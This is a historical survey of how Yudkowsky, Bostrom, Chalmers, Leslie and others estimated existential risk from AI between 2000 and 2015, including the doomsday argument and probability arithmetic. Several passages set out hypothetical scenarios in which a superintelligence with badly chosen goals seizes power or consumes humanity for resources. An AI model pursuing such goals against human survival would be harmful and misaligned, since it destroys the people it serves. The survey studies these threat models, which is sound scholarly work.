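# Early estimates of existential risk from AI, 2000 to 2015

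## What the early estimates were estimates of

An existential risk from artificial intelligence is a danger that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. Between about 2000 and 2015, a small number of philosophers, futurists and AI researchers, along with the readers of one internet forum, put figures on that danger. Some gave a personal judgement in an essay or a book. Others answered a conference questionnaire, an interviewer's email or a reader poll, and a few calculated a figure by multiplying the parts of a model. The figures are hard to compare because people were often answering different questions, and all of them were judging a technology that did not yet exist.

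### AI from 2000 to 2015

Most AI of the period was narrow, meaning that a program could do only one job, though sometimes better than any person. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) used two IBM machines as examples. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but much of it would have needed reprogramming before it could work on another kind of problem. Watson beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy in early 2011, but missed a question about Chicago's airports that any American frequent flier could have answered. To move Watson into insurance or call-centre work, engineers would have had to rewrite large parts of it and score new data by hand, which Adams and colleagues likened to performing brain surgery on a worker before each new sort of task. They judged that no system of the day had the common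 sense of a typical five-year-old.

Human-level AI, meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, was a fringe research aim. In a Stanford lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, listed areas where AI tools were already useful, including genomics, medicine, geology and business, but observed that few people were working towards human-level AI. Those who were had begun to call their goal artificial general intelligence, or AGI. According to TIME, the physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, and the researcher Shane Legg came up with it independently in 2002 and popularised it with his former boss, Ben Goertzel.

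Even sympathetic observers thought human-level AI was some way off. In *The Singularity*, the first long treatment of the subject by a leading academic philosopher, Chalmers (2010) argued that the obstacle was software and that nobody was close to finding the right algorithms. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it somewhat more likely than not before 2100. Anyone who estimated the risk in these years therefore had no design to inspect or behaviour to measure, and had to reason from what intelligent machines in general would be like.

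That changed between about 2012 and 2015. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest with far fewer errors than the runner-up. Over the next few years researchers replaced dozens of older methods with deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, and investment followed. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought newspaper coverage to the worry about AI, and by the end of 2015 two well-funded organisations, DeepMind and OpenAI, were openly pursuing AGI. Later forecasters had a fast-improving technology to extrapolate from and a much larger field of experts to ask. There is no sharp line between the early and later estimates, since some people who gave figures in 2013 or 2014 had seen the first results of deep learning.

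### Who gave the figures

Many of the figures came from a few small groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two supporters founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit, in 2000, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its staff worked on how to avoid "unfriendly" AI, a powerful system whose goals are incompatible with human survival or values. At Oxford, Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 to study all kinds of threats to humanity. The AGI conference community, centred on Goertzel, mostly wanted to build AGI. It held regular conferences from 2008, and some of its members met at the University of Tennessee in October 2009 to draft a roadmap. LessWrong, a forum for essays and argument about clear reasoning, opened in 2009 with Yudkowsky as its main writer, and its readers answered regular polls.

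As Chalmers remarked, academics outside these circles had largely ignored the subject, which was discussed on internet forums, in popular books and at the Singularity Institute's workshops. The circles overlapped a good deal. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) referred readers to Yudkowsky for a fuller analysis of how a superintelligence might go wrong, and Chalmers returned to the topic after being invited to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit. Similar figures from several people in these circles were therefore weaker evidence than similar figures from people who did not know each other would have been.

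### The argument they shared

The basic argument is that a machine can exceed human ability, that such a machine may improve itself or build better successors, and that it may pursue goals its makers chose badly.

The idea that machines might take over is older than the field's name. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces it to Alan Turing, who argued in 1951 that a thinking machine would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, explained how machines could become so capable in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design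 a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

Chalmers later set this reasoning out so that an opponent could see exactly what there was to deny:

1. People will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human, within centuries.
2. Within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
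3. Within further decades there will be superintelligence, which Chalmers pictured as AI at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse.

Each premise holds only if there are no what Chalmers called "defeaters", such as a nuclear war that sets technology back, a loss of interest, or a deliberate decision to prevent the research. The argument also assumes that different systems can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. Chalmers made this assumption for simplicity and admitted that someone might reject it.

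These premises do not imply a catastrophe. Chalmers listed the cure of all known diseases and the end of poverty as possible results, along with the end of the human race. Good was even more hopeful, and wrote that the survival of man depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. But he also made his remark about the last invention conditional on the machine being "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control, a condition that Chalmers's quotation leaves out.

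The danger arises at the step about goals. Bostrom imagined people telling a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. To get the answer, it turns the whole solar system into an enormous computer, killing the person who posed the problem and everything else alive. The machine has no malice and reasons correctly, but its makers have mistakenly made a means, more computing power, into a final goal, and the machine is powerful enough to act on that mistake.

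A single percentage for AI catastrophe combines judgements about each of these steps. Two people who disagree about the steps may both estimate 1%, one because they think human-level AI is centuries away and the other because they expect it soon but think its goals will be easy to get right.

### How two figures can differ without disagreement

Two people with the same beliefs can also give different estimates of the risk, such as 5% and 10%, because they have different outcomes, deadlines, conditions or causes in mind.

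Bostrom's term "existential risk" covers more than human extinction. In 2002 he defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He also counted a civilisation that collapses and never recovers, a stable world dictatorship that allows only a small part of what people could have achieved, and a slow evolution towards beings who care about nothing that humans value. He listed a misprogrammed superintelligence twice, once as a cause of sudden extinction and once as a ruler that imposes its faulty goals on whatever comes after. A person's estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe should therefore be at least as high as their estimate for human extinction, and possibly much higher.

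Humans could also go extinct without an existential catastrophe. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* considers a species that descends from humans over millions of years and is better than us by any uncontroversial standard. *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, which would be a disaster under a definition that equates existential risk with human extinction. Definitions based on lost "potential" also have problems, and Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, later examined whether a loss of expected value would serve better. Respondents to the early surveys and polls who noticed such problems had to resolve them for themselves.

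Mass death is also a different measure from existential risk. Bostrom denied that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, though terrible, would be an existential risk, because humanity as a whole could recover. A permanent dictatorship might ruin the future without killing many people. The survey at an Oxford conference in 2008 had separate questions about a million deaths, a billion deaths and extinction, and quoting the answer to one as the answer to another can be badly wrong.

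An estimate's deadline matters because risk accumulates. A danger with a constant 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year has about a 9.5% chance of doing so within a century and about a 63% chance within a thousand years. The deadline matters even more for AI, because the danger arrives with the technology instead of staying constant. A person with Chalmers's views on timing could, without contradiction, give a very low figure for AI catastrophe by 2040 and a substantial one for 2100.

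Then there is the condition. Many early figures are conditional probabilities: they state the chance of a disaster *given* that something else happens first, usually that somebody builds human-level AI. An unconditional probability drops the "given" and has to allow for the possibility that nobody builds it. Take a forecaster who thinks there is a 50% chance of human-level AI this century, and a 10% chance that such AI, if it comes, will cause human extinction before the century is out. Her unconditional figure is the product:

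P(extinction by AI) = P(human-level AI) × P(extinction by AI, given human-level AI) = 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that human-level AI will be built this century, and a 10% chance that it will cause human extinction if it is built. Her overall estimate of the risk is then 5%. If she also thinks that human-level AI has an even chance of leading to superintelligence this century, and that only a superintelligence could cause extinction, her estimate given superintelligence is 20%. She can honestly report 5%, 10% or 20%, depending on whether an interviewer asks for the overall risk, the risk given human-level AI, or the risk given superintelligence.

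Multiplying the probabilities also hides differences between forecasters. A second forecaster who sees only a 10% chance of human-level AI this century, but a 50% chance of extinction if it arrives, also gets 5%. The two would probably recommend different responses. Forecasters also often don't say whether they assume that people will work hard on safety in the meantime or carry on as they are.

Some figures cover AI alone and others cover everything that might destroy humanity. If our first forecaster puts extinction from war, disease and all other causes at 3% this century, her total, including 5% for AI, is 8%. The probabilities add because humanity can die out only once. A total alone doesn't show how much of the risk comes from AI. Bostrom's 2002 minimum of 25% covers all causes and has no deadline. He ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the possible causes of sudden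 extinction, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. He offered the ranking mainly as a basis for discussion and attached no percentages to it, so his figure for AI can't be worked out from it.

The causes of extinction also affect one another. Bostrom argued that superintelligence, though dangerous, would help people manage other risks, so he wanted it to arrive before advanced nanotechnology. On this view, AI could be a leading cause of extinction and still reduce the overall risk.

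### Probability without frequencies

Nobody can estimate the risk of human extinction by counting past cases, as an insurer can with house fires. Bostrom noted that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent. Asteroids are a partial exception because smaller impacts leave traces, and he cited an estimate that a body at least a kilometre across strikes the Earth about once every half a million years. Advanced AI has no such record of milder cases. Humanity's long survival offers little reassurance, even about natural dangers, because anyone able to ask about the odds must have ancestors who survived, whether the odds were good or bad.

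The early estimates are subjective probabilities, numbers that express how strongly a person believes something. Bostrom defined the probability of a risk as the "best current subjective estimate" of it. His example was the first atomic bomb test, which some people at the time feared would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counted the test as an existential risk because the people who had to decide could not yet rule it out.

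Such numbers are not arbitrary. Good was a Bayesian statistician, and Gizmodo describes the Bayesian method as starting from a personal belief and revising it as evidence comes in. He gave the existence of God a small positive probability because no evidence could have moved him from a probability of exactly zero. The parts of an estimate must also be consistent with one another, as in the multiplication above.

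The method provides no outside check on its estimates. For ordinary events, one can test whether those a forecaster calls 10% likely happen about a tenth of the time, or ask her to bet. Bostrom pointed out that a bet on human extinction makes no sense, because the winner could never collect. One can at least test the intermediate steps. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, though one miss on a better-than-even forecast proves little.

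Well-placed people can differ widely in their estimates of catastrophic risk. Bostrom repeats two reports from the Cold War. President Kennedy is said to have put the chance of nuclear war with the Soviet Union at one point at between one in three and one in two. John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped shape early American nuclear strategy, was reportedly absolutely certain that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it. Both men were reasoning about weapons that already existed and a rival they could observe.

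## Statements in early writing about the singularity

The earliest writers in this field mostly described the danger from AI without giving a figure. They wrote about the "singularity", the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's, and many of them thought that nobody could predict events beyond it. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who made the word popular, wrote in the abstract of a 1993 essay that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "the human era will be ended" shortly afterwards. This isn't an estimate of extinction risk, because the human era could also end if people turned themselves into something else. Vinge also asked whether people could avoid such progress or at least guide it, so he did not treat the outcome as settled.

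Yudkowsky decided how to spend his life after reading a paragraph by Vinge. He left the fullest record of how one person's view of the danger developed. In 1996 he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. In 2006 he was warning that people who wrongly believed their AI was friendly could cause a global catastrophe.

### Yudkowsky from 1996 to 1998

In November 1996 Yudkowsky, then 17, announced on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for technological optimists, that he had published an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" (*Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*). The essay offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He also meant it to show that discussing life after the singularity was futile, because beings smarter than humans would be incomprehensible.

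In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) told the same list that he had got large chunks of the essay wrong. In 1996 he had been sure that "the Powers", his name for superintelligences, would be ethical, and had concluded that he would survive and become one of them. In 1998 he was still sure that they would be ethical, but he no longer thought this would keep anyone alive. He thought the Powers might take people apart for spare atoms because it was efficient, even if humans posed no threat.

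In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) held that moral questions are questions of truth, so a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what was really worth doing and act on it. He expected any arbitrary goals its programmers had given it to fade, because they had no deeper justification, would have to survive each time the machine rebuilt its own mind, and would not come back once lost. He gave an 85% chance that there is some level of intelligence beyond which rational goals are certain to prevail over arbitrary ones, at least in AIs that humans could design. He thought this outcome nearly certain even if no such level exists.

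The 85% measures his confidence that programmed goals would not last. It does not cover whether humans would survive. He thought that depended on whether superintelligences would still need matter, whether they would value humans, and whether they would upgrade people by force. If they needed matter and did not value humans, everyone would die. If they valued humans, people would either become superintelligent themselves or remain human, perhaps in a simulated world. If they neither needed matter nor cared about humans, they would probably leave people alone or even give them resources. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions and concluded that he did not have "the vaguest idea" of the answers. He did not say how likely each case was, so they do not yield a probability of extinction.

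In the same essay he listed sixteen reasons why superintelligences might leave the human world more or less alone, and rated them from "not plausible" to "moderate probability". The last was that they might have arbitrary goals, perhaps ones programmed by humans. He rated this "very slightly plausible" and warned that trying to program such goals was incredibly dangerous. Within three years, his plans for a safe AI depended on humans giving it goals in a very similar way.

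### Why nanotechnology made AI seem urgent

Yudkowsky wanted to develop superintelligence faster, despite the risk that it might kill everyone, because he expected something else to destroy the world first. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) named AI as the best candidate for creating the singularity and nanotechnology as the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. By nanotechnology he meant the machines that the engineer Eric Drexler had described in *Engines of Creation*, which build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves.

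Yudkowsky thought that "nanowar", the large-scale military use of nanotechnology, was far more likely and far more deadly than an accident in which runaway nanomachines turned the Earth into what futurists called "grey goo". He argued that nanoweapons lack the built-in limitations of nuclear weapons, which help to explain why the Cold War never became a nuclear war. He pictured powerful organisations racing to develop nanoweapons and using them at once for blackmail or attack, while individuals inside and outside those organisations tried to seize control. He thought most of the Earth's population would probably be casualties, with a "significant probability" that humanity would be wiped out. He put no figure on this, and admitted that he found the course of events hard to visualise. A few paragraphs earlier, however, he had stated flatly that, without intervention, his projection of the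 future ended with nanoweapons destroying the world, so readers could derive very different probabilities from the same page.

He did give probabilities for when nanotechnology would arrive. He gave it a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020 and a 50% chance of arriving by 2012, though he had since moved the 50% date to 2010 or earlier. His best guess was 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading, the copying of human minds into computers. Each estimate assumed that progress continued at its current rate and that none of the other breakthroughs came first. On these estimates, AI would come about ten years too late to help. But he thought that money and programmers could speed up AI fairly easily, but not uploading, so he proposed to build a self-improving AI by 2010, or preferably by 2005.

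Yudkowsky was 95% confident that nanotechnology would arrive within a certain period, but nobody had built Drexler's machines by 2020, after that period was over. The case for haste depended on this prediction. He wrote that, given the danger, people could not be at all picky about what kind of singularity they got. He thought it would be a mistake even for supporters of AI and supporters of uploading to sabotage each other, because this would make both less likely and nanowar more likely. If he had expected nanotechnology later, there would have been much more reason to be picky.

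Other messages from the period also linked nanotechnology and AI. *Major Technologies*, sent to the Extropians list in January 1999, predicts that the first uses of nanotechnology will be entirely destructive. As a remedy, it calls for people to attempt a singularity as soon as nanotechnology could supply the computers to run a self-improving AI. Yudkowsky had a similar fallback, in which people could design a crude AI in advance and make up for its lack of intelligence with the enormous speed of nanotechnological computers. He also suggested survival stations in space, so that some humans would outlive a nanowar and build an AI later.

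*Paths to the Singularity* (2002) discussed nanotechnology as a route to the singularity, mainly through a massive increase in computing power. It was posted to SL4, a mailing list for people already comfortable with the most startling ideas about the future. Yudkowsky had begun to doubt that nanotechnology would arrive all at once. In *Re: No nanotech before AI* (2000), he suggested that nanomaterials might start at thousands or millions of dollars a gram and become about ten times cheaper each year, reaching a dollar a kilogram in roughly six to nine years. A gradual arrival would give people more time to prepare, though he did not withdraw his forecast of nanowar in that message.

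### Friendly AI and the order of the dangers

In June 2001 Yudkowsky still wanted AI to be developed before nanotechnology, but he now thought that its makers had to give it the right goals. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" for a system whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them, however intelligent it becomes. He adopted Bostrom's term "existential risk" and wrote that most forms of unFriendly AI would cause the sudden extinction of intelligent life from Earth. This was his strongest written statement about AI to that date, but it is conditional on someone building such an AI, and he did not say how likely that was.

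Yudkowsky thought the consequences would be so severe because he expected a very rapid intelligence explosion. The resulting AI, in his view, would develop nanotechnology and have at least the potential for nearly absolute physical power over the world. It could also protect people from all other dangers, acting as a kind of operating system for the solar system that would make it impossible to kill or harm anyone without their permission. He also thought that even a less powerful Friendly AI could work on defences against nanoweapons and refuse to build the weapons.

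This made AI both a danger and a cure, and Yudkowsky had an argument for facing it first. Success in building safe AI would reduce the risk from nanotechnology more than success with safe nanotechnology would reduce the risk from AI. Bostrom, as noted above, also wanted superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology. Some invented figures show how the argument works. Suppose that each technology has a 20% chance of destroying humanity when it arrives, and that a safe AI would remove the danger from nanotechnology completely. If AI comes first, humanity faces only the AI risk, which is 20%. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both:

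0.2 + (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.36

The total is 36%. Building AI first is safer even if AI is very dangerous, as long as someone will eventually build it and waiting doesn't make it any safer.

The second condition matters most. Anyone who thinks that extra decades of research would greatly reduce the danger from AI could reasonably prefer to wait and accept the risk from nanotechnology in the meantime. Yudkowsky thought waiting would make things worse. As computers became more powerful, people would need less skill to build an AI, but no less skill to make it Friendly. Eventually any good hacker might be able to build one, or somebody might create one by accident. With enormous computing power, people could also evolve an AI by trial and error instead of designing it, which would make Friendliness harder and give careless projects an advantage. He wrote that humanity might get through that situation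 with ten leading projects, but not with a hundred. He concluded that it would be best to build Friendly AI soon after computers first became powerful enough.

He rejected both regulating AI research and giving it up. He thought legislators would probably enforce appealing but unworkable rules, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and that a ban would leave the work to countries or groups that cared less about safety. To explain why people still liked the idea of a ban, he compared two choices. The first offers a 5% chance of avoiding existential risk entirely and a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk, while the second carries a 20% risk for certain. The overall risk of the first is 85.5%, more than four times that of the second, but people who find every existential risk equally unacceptable may prefer it because it seems to offer an escape from the risk. He used these percentages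 to illustrate a point about psychology, not to estimate the risk from AI.

At this stage he still thought the problem was manageable. He expected a project to spend at most a tenth as much programming effort on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. He also assumed that programmers would make mistakes, and wanted an AI that would want to learn what they had meant and correct the errors itself.

### What had changed by 2006

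Yudkowsky's best-known early work on the danger of AI is the chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008. In a draft from August 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) opened with the claim that by far the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. He worried that researchers might assemble an intelligent program from parts that happened to work, without deeply understanding the whole, and believe without good reason that it would be friendly. He compared them to alchemists, who knew why they wanted gold but could not explain why their chemicals should turn lead into gold rather than gold into lead. He wrote that mistaken confidence opens "an obvious path to global catastrophe", whereas ignorance is not deadly in itself if the researchers know they are ignorant. The claim is conditional,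 and he attached no percentage to it.

Yudkowsky's views had changed most since 1998 on where a superintelligence would get its goals. He had once believed that intelligence would lead any mind to the same moral truths. Now he stressed the variety of possible minds, and wrote that two AI designs might be less alike than a human and a petunia. His example was old science-fiction magazine covers on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress, drawn by artists who assumed that an alien would share human tastes. Yudkowsky granted that an advanced insect might be able to notice how soft human skin is and re-engineer itself to like it, but argued that it would have no wish to, because it already prefers hard shells.

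The same reply works against his own 1998 argument that a machine able to rewrite itself would discard arbitrary goals in favour of rational ones. A machine judges each proposed change by the goals it already has, which usually give it no reason to replace them. If this is right, nothing will correct a badly chosen goal later. The outcome then depends on the goals the makers put in at the start, and an AI whose goals they have not carefully specified will probably be fatal. If it is wrong, the makers' choices hardly matter.

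Yudkowsky's attitude to human extinction had also changed. In 1998 he had asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater". This was consistent with his expectation that the successor would know what was truly good. Once he thought the successor might care about nothing of value, he could no longer expect human deaths to achieve anything good. He still described people as raw material, but the AI that killed them was now indifferent, whereas in 1998 it had discovered the purpose of existence. In the chapter's most quoted sentence, he wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

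Yudkowsky always thought that an AI could rise very quickly from modest abilities to overwhelming power, a point he later debated at length with the economist Robin Hanson in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). His growing fear of AI therefore had little to do with a higher estimate of its abilities, and nothing to do with dangerous behaviour by the AI systems of the time.

Yudkowsky was open about having been wrong. In autobiographical blog essays from 2008, he described his 1996 self as caught in an "affective death spiral" around intelligence, meaning that his admiration for it led him to credit it with ever more good qualities. The Singularity Institute's purpose changed along with his views. In 2000 he wanted an institute to help bring about the singularity, but *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, later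 gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

### Kurzweil and de Garis

Few people outside these circles associated the singularity with such fears, because the best-known writer on it was the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer recalled that his 2008 conversation with Yudkowsky went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

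The publisher of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) presented it as a guide to "the most transforming and thrilling period" in human history, which would bring inconceivable heights of intelligence, material progress and longevity. Kurzweil was a little more reserved. He called the singularity neither utopian nor dystopian, and expected it in about 2045. He also thought that people would merge with their machines, and Joy (2000), a computer scientist, recalled hearing him argue that humans would become robots or fuse with them. If that happened, *Homo sapiens* might disappear without anyone being killed, and Kurzweil would consider that a success.

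In *The Artilect War* (2005), Hugo de Garis, a researcher who had tried to build artificial brains, predicted a war over whether to build godlike machines, which he called "artilects". People who wanted to build them would fight people who feared that artilects would exterminate humanity, and he expected billions to die. Humans would do the killing, possibly before anyone had built an artilect. An estimate of the number of people killed by superintelligent machines would therefore exclude these deaths, even though AI would be the cause of the war.

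### Reasons for not giving a number

Yudkowsky's first reason for not estimating the risk was that no estimate would have changed what he did. In 1998 he wrote that it "really doesn't matter what the relative probabilities are", and that his dedication to the singularity would be much the same if they varied between 0% and 90%. He reasoned that humanity was certain to die out eventually and that some generation would have to choose between the singularity and extinction, so there was no point in delaying the choice. The range shows how little the odds mattered to him and is not an estimate of the risk. His reasoning does not help people who care a great deal whether humans survive this century, because a 90% chance of extinction would plainly give them a reason to do something else.

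In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky described the standard way of choosing between actions, which is to multiply the probability of each possible future by its value and add up the results. In his example, one action leads to nanowar with a probability of 30% and to the singularity with a probability of 50%, while another lowers these to 20% and 45%. The choice depends on the differences between the actions, here ten percentage points for nanowar and five for the singularity, and not on how high the risk was to begin with. He added that he had never done the arithmetic for a real decision. He thought that getting the relative quantities right to within a factor of ten should be enough, and that if it wasn't, this was the wrong method for the decision. The 30% only illustrated the method, and it would be a mistake to quote it as his estimate of the chance of nanowar.

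This is a good argument about choosing between actions, but it does not make the overall level of risk irrelevant. Someone deciding whether to work on AI or malaria needs at least a rough idea of how likely an AI disaster is, because reducing a risk that is already close to zero achieves little.

By 2006 Yudkowsky's reason for not giving a figure was the lack of evidence. He pointed out that people have no past cases to count and no well-tested theory that could rule out an AI catastrophe, though physicists have such theories for some other proposed accidents. He thought this made AI more worrying. The lack of evidence prevents a precise figure, but others, including Bostrom, were willing to offer a rough one. At a summit hosted by the Singularity Institute in 2006, Bostrom said that the published estimates of existential risk, including his own, were "grabbed from a hat, to some extent",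 according to IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007). He thought they were useful anyway, because with so much at stake even a risk of 1% or 2% would be worth worrying about.

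## Extinction figures in books and papers

Between 1996 and 2006, four authors and one British government review published assessments of how likely humanity was to come to an early end. All considered many kinds of danger, and none gave a separate figure for AI. The assessments also covered different outcomes and periods, including extinction within five centuries, an existential disaster with no deadline, and the end of present civilisation by 2100.

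### John Leslie's 30%

The philosopher John Leslie published the earliest of these figures in his book *The End of the World* (1996). He felt inclined to say that humanity's chance of avoiding extinction for the next five centuries was encouragingly high, "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". The engineer Ronald Bracewell quoted the sentence in a review of the book, Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996). It leaves a 30% chance of extinction, and since 70% was the most that Leslie would allow for survival, 30% was his minimum. Aird (2020), who compiled a database of such estimates, recorded it as "at or above 30%". If the risk is the same in each of the five centuries, it comes to about 6.9% a century:

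1 − 0.7^(1/5) ≈ 0.069

A month before the book came out, Leslie (1996) wrote in *The end is nigh* that he had at first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%, and had then raised this to 40%. The difference between this and the book's 30% probably reflects how rough the judgement was, since he published the two figures only a month apart.

He called the 5% a "guesstimate" but based it on a review of dangers. He wrote that nuclear weapons were spreading to poor countries and that the risk of accidental war might be higher than ever. An aggressor might release an engineered disease after vaccinating its own people, and the vaccine might fail. Warming could release methane from land and seabed, which would cause more warming and release more methane. He also covered the loss of the ozone layer, new diseases spreading through crowded cities, and physics experiments that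 might set off a chain reaction in matter or in space itself.

Leslie thought that a disaster with self-copying nanomachines was probably two or three centuries away, but that ordinary computers were a threat in the near future. They helped to control nuclear weapons, to a degree that governments kept secret, and ran information systems that might break down catastrophically. He also reported that AI researchers often expected computers to overtake humans in the coming century. Several researchers thought it might be good if computers replaced everyone, because computers could be happier, longer-lived and cleverer, and at least one was working towards this. Leslie replied that it was far from clear that computers would ever be conscious, and that without consciousness they would not have lives worth living.

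Leslie worried about people who wanted machines to replace humanity, whereas Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared that programmers would give a powerful machine the wrong goals by mistake. Leslie's other two computer dangers did not require intelligent machines. His book listed "disasters connected with computers" as one of more than twenty dangers.

Nobody can work out how much of the 30% belongs to that entry. Leslie discussed each danger separately but declined to combine the results mathematically, saying that the total risk could not exceed 100%. Simple addition can exceed that limit, since six independent dangers with a 20% chance each would add up to 120%. Bracewell pointed out in Times Higher Education that the standard actuarial method avoids this problem by combining the chances of surviving each danger. In this example, the chance of surviving all six is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about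 26%, so the total risk is about 74%. He complained that Leslie had ignored this method and told readers "merely what he feels inclined to say". The criticism is fair, although the result would have been no more reliable than Leslie's guesses about each danger.

### The doomsday argument

Leslie raised his estimate from 5% to 40% because of the "doomsday argument", not because he had learned anything new about bombs, viruses or computers. The cosmologist Brandon Carter had devised the argument about a dozen years earlier, and the astrophysicist Richard Gott had later rediscovered it. It uses the number of people who have lived so far to show that extinction is closer than it seems.

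Leslie introduced the doomsday argument with an imaginary universe in which 100,000 technological civilisations of similar size will eventually exist. If everybody believed that they lived in the earliest one, only about one person in 100,000 would be right, so each person should be reluctant to believe it. Leslie applied the same reasoning to a person's place in human history. Because the population has grown so fast, roughly one in ten of all the humans ever born are alive today. If humanity dies out soon, people living now have a fairly ordinary place in history. If it colonises the galaxy, their place is extraordinary, because perhaps fewer than one in ten million humans will have lived when they did.

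The size of the effect is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose there are only two possibilities: either 200 billion humans will ever live, or 200 trillion will. Before considering the argument, you give the smaller total a probability of 1%. You then treat yourself as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If the total is 200 billion, your chance of having exactly the place in the birth order that you do have, somewhere around the 60 billionth, is one in 200 billion. If the total is 200 trillion, it is one in 200 trillion. Your place in the order is therefore 1,000 times more probable if the total is small. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

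P(small total, given your place) = (0.01 × 1,000) / (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1) = 10 / 10.99 ≈ 0.91

The probability of the smaller total has risen from 1% to 91%. The result still depends on the starting probability. Someone who started at one in 100,000 would end up at only about 1%.

Leslie used the argument much more cautiously. He raised the probability from 5% (odds of 1 to 19) to 40% (odds of 2 to 3), which multiplies the odds by about 13 rather than 1,000. In *Risking human extinction*, Leslie (1999) wrote that people might accept the argument in a weakened form, and that humans might still have a good chance of surviving the next five centuries.

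In Gott's version, according to Aird's database, there was a 5% chance that humanity would either die out within 5,100 years or last more than 7.8 million years. The calculation assumes that the species is 200,000 years old and that we are looking at it at a random moment in its existence. There is then a 95% chance that we are in the middle 95% of its history and that its future is between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. The same assumptions put the risk of extinction in the next five centuries at 500/200,500, or about 0.25%, which is less than a hundredth of Leslie's figure. Gott's calculation uses only the age of the species, whereas Leslie began with an assessment of present dangers and also took into account that so many of the humans born so far are alive now.

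Bostrom thought the doomsday argument might be sound in theory, but that applying it to humanity would be a mistake because some of the necessary conditions did not hold. *Apocalypse Not Just Now*, in the London Review of Books, called the argument a "probabilistic illusion" that relied on hidden assumptions. Bracewell objected to the whole style of reasoning because no observation could prove it wrong.

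The argument is especially awkward to use for AI. It depends on thinking of yourself as a random member of some group, and Bostrom noted that nobody had solved the problem of who belongs to that group. If conscious machines belong, then machines that replaced humanity would not end the series of observers and might make it far longer. If only humans belong, the argument raises the probability of every kind of early extinction in the same proportion, so it can't show whether AI is more dangerous than nuclear war.

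Much of Leslie's estimate depends on this argument. Without it, the figures in his article imply a 5% risk over five centuries, or about 1% a century.

### Bostrom's minimum of 25%

Bostrom rejected Leslie's use of the doomsday argument but was no more optimistic. In his 2002 paper he wrote that it would be "misguided" to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He described two ways of estimating the risk, which he called direct and indirect.

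The direct method is to list the ways in which things could go wrong, give each a probability, and subtract the total from one:

P(success) = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …)

Adding the probabilities is correct as long as each *p* is the chance that that danger is the one that ruins humanity's future, because only one can be. To estimate these probabilities, Bostrom wanted to know how much harder it is to build a worldwide defence against destructive nanomachines than to build the machines, how long governments could keep the technology under strict control, and how likely superintelligence is to arrive before advanced nanotechnology. He admitted that people could only guess.

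The indirect method relies on general facts about the world and so needs fewer guesses about technology. Bostrom considered four kinds of evidence.

- **The Fermi paradox.** People have seen no sign of extraterrestrial life, although there must be many planets like Earth. At least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads visibly through space must therefore be extremely improbable. If humanity has not yet passed that step, it has reason to fear the future, since nearly every advanced civilisation may destroy itself. But the improbable step could easily lie in the past, for example in the origin of life or of complex cells. Bostrom concluded that the paradox could not tell people much, unless they found independent life on another planet, which would be bad news.
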